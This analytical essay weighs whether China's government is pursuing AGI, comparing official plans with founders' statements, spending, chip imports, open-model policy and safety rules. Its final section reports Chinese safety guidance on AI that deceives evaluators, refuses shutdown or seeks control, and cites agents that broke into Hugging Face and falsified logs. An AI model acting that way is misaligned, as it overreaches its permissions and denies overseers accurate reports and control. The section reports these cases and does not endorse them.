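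Chinese leaders could have left AGI undated because they think it is far off, because they haven't thought much about it, or because they think it is close and don't want to say so. The public documents would look much the same in each case, so the lack of a date is little evidence for any of them. ChinaTalk concluded in early 2025 that there was "no clear evidence" that senior policymakers believed in short timelines, which is a weaker claim than saying they don't.

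Even a leader who privately expected AGI by 2035 would have good reasons to keep the year out of a plan. In China's system, a published date becomes a target, and someone is held responsible if it is missed. Lower officials would also compete to beat it, a habit Xi complained about in January 2026.

Chinese officials also have a foreign-policy reason not to give a public date for AGI. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic takes this as a description of policy, while the believer calls it diplomacy, meant to avoid alarming American policymakers further. A public forecast of Chinese AGI would have strengthened the case in Washington for tighter chip controls, so Ding had reason to make this statement whether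 or not he believed it.

Saying nothing also creates suspicion. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in many discussions of AI among Chinese, American and European experts, finds Chinese official statements on AGI more cautious than the American debate. It reports that Americans guess at what China has left unsaid, and that some even wonder whether China is hiding a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. A date several decades away might calm such fears, if Americans believed it.

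The lack of a date for AGI in China's public plans is better evidence about how the state organises its work than about what its leaders believe. A crash programme needs chipmakers, laboratories and funders to work to a common timetable. The public plans include such timetables for chips, factories and the spread of AI, but not for AGI.

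## How do Chinese AI companies' claims about AGI compare with state language?

Several founders of Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, a goal that does not appear in any national plan. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, made the best-known statement in a 2024 interview: "Our destination is AGI." Chan notes that Liang used the English acronym in a Chinese sentence, which avoids the ambiguity of 通用人工智能, a term with two English translations.

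### DeepSeek before and after outside money

Liang chose this goal before DeepSeek had a product to sell. He ran High-Flyer, an investment fund that uses AI to trade. In Waves' May 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he called AGI probably one of the hardest things his team could do next and said the new company's models had no direct connection with finance. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a second interview, from July 2024, about why Chinese companies settle for copying and quick commercial products and how Liang hopes to encourage more original work.

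State media repeated DeepSeek's AGI ambition once the company became famous. In January 2025, CGTN (2025) told its foreign audience that Liang had founded DeepSeek to advance "general artificial intelligence (AGI)". It described the company as a place for long-term basic research, unlike an ordinary business.

In June 2026, DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time. Liang had told them beforehand that he put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. A transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors then leaked. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on the state-owned outlet Yicai, reports that he called computing power the biggest constraint. He thought China trailed the United States mainly in access to resources, and much less in know-how.

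Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* records one investor asking how long China would need to fix its shortage of computing power "so it doesn't hold AGI back". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says the leaked minutes show a belief that machines that learn automatically will inevitably become generally intelligent. It adds that DeepSeek is looking much further ahead than China's current hardware limits.

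*DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company suspended a second funding round after the leak. The viral posts it describes were about DeepSeek's reliance on chips from the American company Nvidia and about China's gap in AI. Liang's ambition to build AGI was already known, and a state-owned outlet reported that he still held it.

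### Alibaba's turn to superintelligence

Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI in more commercial terms. Early in 2025 he called it the company's ultimate goal and said it would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. ChinaTalk's staged debate quotes him as adding that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry.

On 24 September 2025 Wu devoted his keynote at Alibaba's annual conference in Hangzhou to the road to superintelligence. Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, says no major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence before. She contrasts the speech with the years after 2020, when big companies stopped offering grand visions and talked about compliance. In 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's financial regulators, and the stock-market listing of Alibaba's sister company Ant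 had collapsed.

English versions make Wu sound slightly more certain than he was. Geopolitechs' transcript of the speech, *Alibaba CEO*, says that AGI "now appears inevitable", and Johnson's Jamestown essay quotes him as calling it a certainty. In the Chinese sentence that Chan prints, Wu says that AGI has become a certainty "in the industry's view" (在行业看来). He evidently shared that view, since he went on to describe what would come after AGI.

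He repeated the message that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen (Zhang, 2025), but used new names for the stages. AGI was now the second of three. In September he had called the second stage "autonomous action" and said the world was already in it.

### Three start-ups and some doubters

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, also uses ambitious language about AGI. ChinaTalk's debate quotes Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, on research into "superintelligence and superalignment" (superalignment means keeping a superintelligent system in line with human wishes). Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has said the company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he thought of AGI as a moonshot, and he has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Yan Junjie of MiniMax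 compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communists' year-long retreat across China in the 1930s. The comparison suggests he expected AGI to be hard to achieve, but he didn't say when he expected it.

Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, disagreed, saying that the most powerful AI of the day was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. ChinaTalk also counts Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI among the doubters because it backed away from building its own foundation models, though a company might do that for lack of money. The investor Allen Zhu called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, but by February 2025 he said DeepSeek had almost made him believe in it.

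Afra Wang sees a "faith gap" in China, where people in technology constantly use the word "AGI" without believing in it. Her evidence is five weeks of conversations in three cities. Brookings finds that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, with Liang and Wu as exceptions. The founders of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax also talk about AGI, but most of them treat it more as a research goal than as the turning point in human history that Brookings is writing about.

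### The AGI-Next meeting

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua and Zhipu held a public meeting called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of it. Despite the meeting's name, the speakers spent most of their time on coding, memory, customers and computing power. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that several executives wanted to move from chatbots to agents that can do complex work.

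Tang told the audience that China's open-source models might make the country look closer to the United States than it is. Most American models are closed, he said, so the gap could still be widening. He described superintelligence as a machine that might exceed people "in certain areas" by combining computers' abilities to store more, write more complicated logic and search faster than people can. Eddie Wu would be unlikely to call this superintelligence, since chess programs already exceed people in one area.

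Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, was more modest still, less than four months after Alibaba's chief executive had promised to help bring in the era of superintelligence. Lin said that what people now call AGI is about the "long tail", the rare problems that users can't find help with anywhere else. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, he said 20% and called that very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said that serving customers used up most of what his own side had.

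Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that AI was already teaching itself in narrow settings. He cited Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

Yang Zhilin said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. He took this claim from a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot.

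The computer scientist Zhang Bo, who closed the meeting, said that people fear conscious machines most, but that company leaders may not need to think that far ahead. He wanted them to treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like water or electricity. Xi and Gao Wen describe AI in much the same way.

### Wu's speech beside the AI Plus Opinions

The State Council (2025) published its AI Plus Opinions four weeks before Wu's keynote. Both texts describe agents working across the economy, support open-source models and promise a revolution. The State Council expects "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces, a Marxist term for labour, tools and technology.

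Wu described three stages on the way to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting in the world, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. AI Plus roughly corresponds to his second stage. A comparison on five points shows that his account and state language differ mostly on the third.

Wu defines AGI as AI with human-level ability and superintelligence as AI that exceeds it. AI Plus uses neither term. The State Council tells officials to set up systems for assessing what models can do, but doesn't specify any ability that a model should reach.

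Neither Wu nor the State Council gives a year for AGI or superintelligence. Wu's dates were for Alibaba's three-year investment plan and a tenfold rise in its data centres' energy use between 2022 and 2032. The State Council's dates are for AI adoption and the economy.

**Self-improvement.** In Wu's third stage, AI must first get raw data from the physical world instead of relying largely on people's summaries, as it does now. For example, a car company plans next year's model from customer surveys, and Wu thinks an AI with all of the vehicle's own data could design a far better car. Models must then learn to build their own training infrastructure and upgrade their own designs. The State Council wants its assessment systems to promote the "iterative enhancement" of models, but by engineers rather than by the models themselves.

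**Job loss.** Wu said on stage that AGI would free people from 80% of routine work so that they could create and explore. He thought that agents and robots might one day outnumber people, but was confident that higher productivity would create new demand, as it had before. He had been less gentle earlier in the year, when he treated the world's wages as the size of his market. The State Council is more worried than Wu and has ordered checks on the risk to jobs.

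**Winner-takes-all competition.** Wu predicted that the world might have only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms, and he wanted Alibaba to own one. He did not say that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others. The State Council calls AI an international public good and promises to help poorer countries acquire it, but those countries would benefit less than Alibaba from a market with so few suppliers.

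Wu's third stage also depends on the adoption that AI Plus would bring, because models can't learn from the raw data of factories, cars and hospitals until those places use AI. Alibaba can therefore treat AI Plus as a step towards superintelligence, while officials treat it as an end in itself. This is stronger evidence than the passages Johnson quotes from the Opinions for his claim that deployment and frontier research reinforce each other, but it doesn't show that the State Council had superintelligence in mind.

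### Other companies and other official texts

Wu is only one executive, and AI Plus is the official text least likely to mention AGI. A wider comparison on the same points makes the two sides look closer:

| Point | Companies other than Alibaba | State texts other than AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Tang: superintelligence may exceed people in certain areas | None in national plans; the *People's Daily* in 2023 described AI that reasons from case to case as people do |
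| Date | A DeepSeek researcher: 10–20 years for AI to take over human work | None |
| Self-improvement | Yao: already under way, in narrow settings | The 2017 AI plan seeks AI that learns autonomously |
| Job loss | Yao: people who can use AI are replacing those who can't | The five-year plan wants AI to create jobs |
| Winner takes all | Yao: Chinese teams quickly copy whatever works | Xi: AI is no country's "solo performance"; Gao Wen: the first to reach strong AI controls what follows |

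In 2025, a senior researcher at DeepSeek warned that AI could do most human work within 10–20 years, a warning Chan calls rare. The forecast is about work, but a system with that ability would meet the usual definition of AGI. The Tsinghua text on large models gives the same range, which is far longer than some American forecasts. Chan contrasts Chinese executives' caution with an early 2026 prediction by Microsoft's AI chief that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

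Speakers at AGI-Next made short-term predictions. Tang was sure a new paradigm would appear in 2026, and the moderator said people expected agents to manage one or two weeks of human work that year. Lin thought a breakthrough in memory would take at least another year. These forecasts were about the next product or method, and even the optimists didn't say AGI would follow.

The most alarming statement about competition in the table is Gao's, from the official side. The companies' researchers were much calmer about coming second. Yang Qiang, a professor on the AGI-Next panel, recalled that the internet began in America and that China quickly caught up and produced WeChat. The belief that China can catch up again is convenient for people who expect to be second for a while, but it would be wrong if the leading AI could improve itself too fast for others to catch up.

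### Founders who met Li Qiang and Xi

In January 2025, as DeepSeek was becoming famous, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the coming Government Work Report. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters article republished by Fidelity, describes him as a youthful figure among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. He met Xi within weeks. According to Chan, Yan Junjie received a similar invitation from Li in early 2026, shortly after MiniMax listed in Hong Kong.

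The believer in ChinaTalk's debate counts Liang's meetings as serious state recognition. The sceptic replies that leaders see many technology companies every year, and that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD. Huawei also designs AI chips, as the believer points out, so its seat is weak evidence of how Xi ranks AI. The sceptic's historical example is stronger. Premier Li Keqiang courted Jack Ma in 2013 and praised Alibaba for creating jobs, but regulators still cracked down on Alibaba and other technology firms several years later.

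Premier Li Qiang's later Government Work Reports are a better test. In the 2025 report, he promised an expansion of AI Plus, wide use of large models, and AI phones and computers. The 2026 report, published after Yan's visit, did not mention general AI, so either the founders did not ask for an AGI programme or Li did not give them one.

The meetings show that talking about AGI did not rule out an invitation. Liang had named AGI as his goal months before he met the premier, and Yan had compared the path to AGI to the most revered episode in Party history. The officials who drew up the guest lists presumably knew this. But Liang was invited just as his company was embarrassing its American rivals, which would be enough to explain his invitation.

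### Four explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that the state tolerates companies' AGI ambitions without sharing them. CGTN's profile, the invitations and Wu's appearance at the government-backed Wuzhen conference support this. Chan makes the related point that a government trying to hide its interest in AGI would probably stop executives from using the word so often. After the crackdown that followed Jack Ma's speech, the head of Alibaba is unlikely to have announced a goal that he thought Beijing would dislike. Officials also risk little by tolerating these ambitions, because a company that fails to reach AGI will still have produced models that factories can use.

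Wu's remarks were partly marketing. In a note introducing Afra Wang's column, ChinaTalk's editor thought Wu seemed sincere but saw investors as a bigger influence on what he said. They had just pushed up Alibaba's share price on news of cloud growth and AI spending. Wu's keynote also claimed that superintelligence would need enormous data centres that only a handful of firms could run, which suits a company that sells cloud services.

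The same explanation doesn't fit Liang well. He announced his goal when DeepSeek had no outside investors, and in 2026 he put about $3 billion of his own money into the company, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Some of his backers were pressing him to find more ways to charge customers, so a speech about profits would have pleased them more. He may also have been trying to recruit ambitious young researchers, who like to work on hard problems, but he could still have been sincere about the goal.

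Johnson explains this by the division of labour between state and companies under the new nationwide system. His Jamestown Foundation essay cites Wu's speech as evidence that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But Wu doesn't speak for the Party, and Beijing could let him announce a goal without ever having adopted it.

The companies' remarks at AGI-Next sounded more like requests for government support than accounts of work the state had assigned, which suggests that the state had not assigned AGI to them. Tang said that the government might be able to help by giving people like Lin more time for real innovation and less delivery work, and the moderator called for more money and chips for "China's AGI industry". Zhipu makes a point of serving state customers, so Tang was well placed to know of any such assignment, although he might not have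 mentioned a confidential one on stage.

DeepSeek's funding is more ambiguous evidence. China's national AI fund bought a direct stake for about $150 million, roughly 2% of the round, though at one point it had been expected to lead the investment. The Decoder reports that the fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights. The state therefore has some say in the Chinese company most committed to AGI, but Liang kept control and invested far more himself.

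The last possibility is that official language lags behind the companies' language. It has lagged before, as the Politburo first mentioned general AI five months after ChatGPT appeared. A lag would also explain why the term returned in the five-year plan six months after Wu's speech. But the plan's clause only says "explore", and Xi used neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" in his July 2026 speech, ten months after Wu's. If official language is catching up, it is doing so slowly. The clearest sign that it was catching up would be a national plan that defined general AI by human ability, as Wu does.

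## Do spending, chips and computing power look like a state AGI programme?

If China's government were running a crash programme to build AGI, it would put most of its AI money into a few projects, gather its computing power in one or two places, get those projects the best chips available and keep the results from rivals. Chan's three indicators of a race to AGI are chip imports, centralised computing power and the treatment of open models, which cover all of these signs except money. In February 2026 he saw no sign of a race, and two months later he told a US House committee that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Since then, the evidence on chips has grown stronger in some ways and harder to interpret in others, and the evidence on open models has begun to shift.

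### Where the money goes

The table compares the main Chinese commitments with American spending. The Chinese figures come from ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025, and the American figure from Brookings.

| Commitment | Total | Average per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI megaproject" after the 2017 AI plan | About $300 million | – | Dozens of small research projects |
| Bank of China, five years from 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | $28 billion | Finance for the whole AI industry |
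| Third round of the state chip fund | $47 billion | – | Chinese chipmaking |
| Alibaba, three years from 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $650 billion | $650 billion | Announced AI spending |

The Bank of China's trillion yuan is the largest Chinese sum and the believer's strongest evidence in ChinaTalk's debate. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, announced it in front of officials from the economic planning, science and industry ministries, and called large models a strategic pillar of national security. But the bank is offering loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing, and borrowers have to repay the loans. The programme covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy", the official term for businesses such as drone delivery.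 The sceptic also says that Chinese state banks are notoriously averse to risk, which makes them much more likely to finance a data centre with paying tenants than research into general intelligence. The believer can reply that Ge named computing centres in China's eight official AI hubs as a priority, and that an AGI laboratory could rent those too.

The chip fund supports chip production, which AGI would need. But as the sceptic says, a government worried about its supply of chips for phones, cars and missiles would want the same fund, so the fund doesn't help distinguish an AGI programme from an industrial one.

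State funds have also bought shares in AI developers. ChinaTalk notes that several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and the national AI fund took its stake in DeepSeek in 2026. Some state money therefore now pays for work towards AGI, but it has gone to companies that compete with each other, and the DeepSeek stake was tiny compared with the funds behind Shenzhen's AI plan.

Comparisons between Alibaba's spending and that of American companies depend on the years used. ChinaTalk's sceptic compares Alibaba's average of $17.5 billion a year with what Amazon ($77.8 billion), Microsoft ($75.6 billion) and Google ($52.6 billion) spent in 2024, before Alibaba's plan began. For 2026, which the plan covers, the four American companies announced spending of more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's average. They later raised their plans, and after first-quarter results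 Tom's Hardware put their combined capital spending for the year at about $725 billion. These totals somewhat overstate the gap in AI hardware, because capital spending is a broader category than Alibaba's and includes Amazon's warehouses.

It may also be narrowing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of one of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards by October, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The three companies' orders for this one product total twice the average yearly spending in Alibaba's plan.

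Nearly all of the American money is private, so the gap is weak evidence of what either government wants. If the Chinese government were determined to reach AGI and saw its companies outspent this badly, it would have to make up the difference itself or give all its support to one or two companies. Under the commitments in the table, it is doing neither.

### A network for scattered data centres

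The state's main project for AI computing power is the national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网络), which is meant to let users in one part of China use data centres in another. Demand is concentrated in the coastal cities, while land and electricity are cheaper inland, so a related project, "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (东数西算), puts new data centres in the interior. Chan cites an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* in which Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, describes the network as a long-term effort to organise fragmented resources better.

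A network like this is far more useful for running models than for training very large ones. A hospital in Shanghai can send scans to a model running two thousand kilometres away and hardly notice the delay. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which works best when they are on one site with very fast links between them. A government that wanted to train the largest possible model would start by putting its chips in the same place. Beijing's city government pooled its suppliers' capacity in 2023, but it did so to rent computing power to many teams at once.

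China's chips were scattered in early 2025. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper to fill ten of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building. The chips went into many smaller clusters instead, and a lot of these were underused. MIIT's call for 1,024-chip centres fitted this pattern. Premier Li Qiang visited the big telecoms operators, which run much of the infrastructure, and urged them to make better use of it.

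The network has been slow to fix this. The consultancy Sinolytics warns in its briefing *Chasing artificial general intelligence* that the gap between ambition and capacity will persist unless the work speeds up. In a separate white paper, it blames technical hurdles and inefficient institutions. In January 2026, Xi was still warning provincial leaders against building too far ahead of need.

The state showed interest in ultra-large clusters in the five-year plan, and MIIT soon called for their deployment. This is the best evidence so far that the state wants more than scattered capacity, because clusters of 100,000 chips are useful for training frontier models. Access to them matters as much as their size. A cluster would be part of an AGI programme, rather than general infrastructure rented to a dozen companies, if it were reserved for one team with orders to build general AI.

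Chan watched for a takeover of data centres. The government's handling of Nvidia chips in 2026 is a newer test, because officials were deciding which companies could have them. They divided the scarce and valuable chips among several rivals.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

Nvidia's H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, which was until recently the best chip the company could sell in China. It is a generation or more behind Nvidia's newest products, but Chinese manufacturers had nothing to match it for training. In December 2025 the American government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Reuters reported that month that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million.

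From then on, the Chinese government was the main obstacle. In January 2026 Chinese customs told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Officials later approved imports of several hundred thousand, mostly for three large internet companies, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*. In March PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* relayed new reports of approval, and Nvidia restarted production. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips to them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in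 mid-July.

ByteDance and Tencent finally received some H200 chips in August, under import licences that officials granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November, several big internet companies had about 10,000 each. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

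Six hundred thousand H200s would fill six clusters of 100,000. Keeping those chips in warehouses would be an extraordinary mistake if China's leaders thought that AGI was two or three years away and that the first country to reach it would dominate the others. The warehoused chips are the strongest single piece of evidence against a race, and that evidence is much stronger now than when Chan wrote in February, because Beijing could still have been hesitating over the details then.

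Even so, the chips that Beijing did let in show that it cares about frontier models. In July, according to a report in The Information, as summarised by AsiaOne, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, the everyday running of finished models, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first. They were therefore reserving scarce foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and creating demand for Chinese chips in other work. Beijing would have had less reason to make an exception for training if it cared only about AI in factories and hospitals.

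Officials had reasons to hold back besides helping those chipmakers. Engadget reports worries in Beijing about hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips have to pass through the United States before reaching China so that Washington can collect its 25% cut. Dependence was also a risk, because a Chinese company that had planned around a steady supply of H200s would be in trouble if shipments stopped. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping all its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason.

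Import figures also miss the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. James reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, where the company could still use them remotely. On 16 November the American government, which evidently thought this route mattered, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from reaching Nvidia chips through overseas data centres. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American law bars from China. If so, the import limits hinder Chinese laboratories less than the Hong Kong stockpile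 suggests, and Beijing could favour its own chipmakers without stopping frontier research. Chan's indicator would be more reliable if it counted all the advanced chips that Chinese companies can use, wherever they are.

### Open models under a licence

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Chinese leaders have encouraged this, and Xi praised open source again in July 2026. No government that considered these models decisive weapons would want them freely available.

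Releasing AI models openly serves the state's plans for spreading AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to deploy AI, which helps Chinese factories adopt it and generate more industrial data without the newest chips. By this argument, a country short of advanced hardware gains more from releasing its models than from keeping them closed.

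The government began to qualify its support in the summer. In July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The article links the talks partly to concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list.

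Under the draft, China would ban six of these technologies from export and require licences for the other 17. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among the banned ones software that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure and large models trained on what China classes as "core data". The licensing rules would affect more of ordinary AI development. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, they would cover the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions: its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's leaders. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report, instead says the parameter threshold would apply only to models trained on "important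 data", which would cover fewer models. It names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size.

These thresholds are the closest Chinese policy comes to treating a model as strategic because it is very capable, but the exceptions weaken them considerably. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and companies could keep serving foreign customers through apps and online services. For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences that would let exports go ahead as soon as a company registers them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The wider list also includes 12 solar and five biomedical technologies, so the draft looks more like an attempt to protect industries in which China has an advantage than an attempt to hide an AGI project.

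The temporary registration rule took effect immediately and has not stopped open releases so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases within a week. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rest of the expanded export controls as a proposal.

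Some developers have become more careful anyway. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. They link these decisions to the draft. But Alibaba sells access to Qwen through its cloud business, so it also had a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

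Chan's third indicator has therefore changed since February, but only partly. The government has set out a licensing system for China's strongest models and promised to keep allowing open releases. It could later restrict them by refusing licences, without announcing a new policy. The first refusal of an open release would be better evidence of its intentions than the draft is.

### Too few chips or too little belief

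The believer in ChinaTalk's debate responds to much of this evidence by saying, "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters." On this view, China has no giant training clusters because American export controls have kept the hardware out, so we can't infer what its leaders believe from the lack of clusters.

The export controls bear directly on AGI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that their real target is advanced AI and that restricting semiconductors is only the means. It says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and that experts think training could take millions by 2030. Money seems to be less of a problem. MERICS describes China's AI funding as ample and its access to advanced chips as limited, although Brookings lists a lack of money among the constraints too. Chips were scarce enough in late 2026 that the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s was more than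 six million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese laboratories have also learned to build capable models with less computing power, so the size of a cluster is a less reliable sign of ambition. Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power, by limiting how much of a text the model has to compare with the rest. Part of the saving may have come from training on the outputs of American models.

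The sceptic replies that China added a million or more chips in 2024, and that nobody pooled them because nobody believed strongly enough in AGI. But we don't know how many of the idle chips were fast enough to train a frontier model, or would work together if moved to one place. By late 2026, the chips in Hong Kong give the sceptic a better argument. American controls cannot explain that shortage, because Washington had approved the sales and Beijing kept the chips out.

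China's leaders could still be serious about building AGI if they expect it in ten or fifteen years and think it will require millions of chips. It would then make sense to give up some foreign chips now, if doing so gave Chinese manufacturers the customers they need to catch up. But accepting a shortage of chips for the sake of self-reliance is very hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is imminent.

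Scarcity may not be the whole explanation for the laboratories either. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes a Chinese AI leader who says his colleagues are experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lack the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next paradigm.

The quickest test of the two explanations is whether Beijing accepts the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong. Nvidia has stopped shipping more, so if Beijing keeps refusing them, it is putting its own chip industry ahead of frontier training even when supplies are at their tightest. Figures on idle capacity by chip type would also help, by showing whether China is wasting hardware that its best laboratories could use or merely storing old machines.

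The best evidence will come when Chinese factories can make enough good training chips to ease the shortage. If the government then puts them in one or two clusters reserved for general AI research, scarcity was holding it back. If it sends them to cloud companies, telecoms operators and provincial data centres, as it did with the million chips of 2024, then export controls were never the main reason why China had no state AGI programme.

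## What do China's safety rules and diplomacy assume about future AI?

Since 2024, Chinese officials have published guidance on AI systems that deceive their operators or resist being shut down. Officials who expected AI to match or surpass people would want rules for such systems, but the rules that companies must obey mostly concern what chatbots write and who may offer them to the public.

### Three versions of one framework

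The main official catalogue of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, first published in September 2024. The committee issued a second version in 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Specialist bodies, research institutes and companies worked on the third version under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

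None of the three versions is a law, so a company that ignores the committee's advice breaks no rule. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the Chinese government issued the third version, which makes it sound more binding than it is. The advice can become more binding later. A column on the Korean news site OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, describes how the framework feeds into national standards, then into rules for each industry and finally into company practice. One related standard already covers the identity of AI agents, but its GB/Z prefix marks it as guidance too.

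The 2024 version warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people, all far beyond the abilities of that year's products. It also warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which would take a knowledgeable assistant but not AGI. In the second version, the committee made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar cited by OhmyNews, says the second version also added indirect harms, such as those to employment and ethics.

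Wen says the third version responds to AI that carries out tasks, as software agents or robots, because an agent's actions in cyberspace can now affect the physical world. The committee wants operators to manage an agent rather like an employee, giving it its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having a person approve its riskiest operations, and cancelling its credentials when they retire it. The columnist concludes that China has redefined agents as actors within an organisation instead of tools, but I.T. departments already treat ordinary software accounts in much the same way, and two months earlier Xi had called AI "a trusted tool for humanity".

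The committee also analyses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down. In 2024 a warning about such behaviour was largely a forecast, but by September 2026 news outlets were reporting it. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

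So the third version assumes less about future AI than the first did. An official could take its advice on deceptive agents seriously while thinking that AGI was fifty years away. The 2024 warning about self-aware machines is better evidence that people close to the regulator have thought about AI much more capable than today's, although they didn't say when it might arrive.

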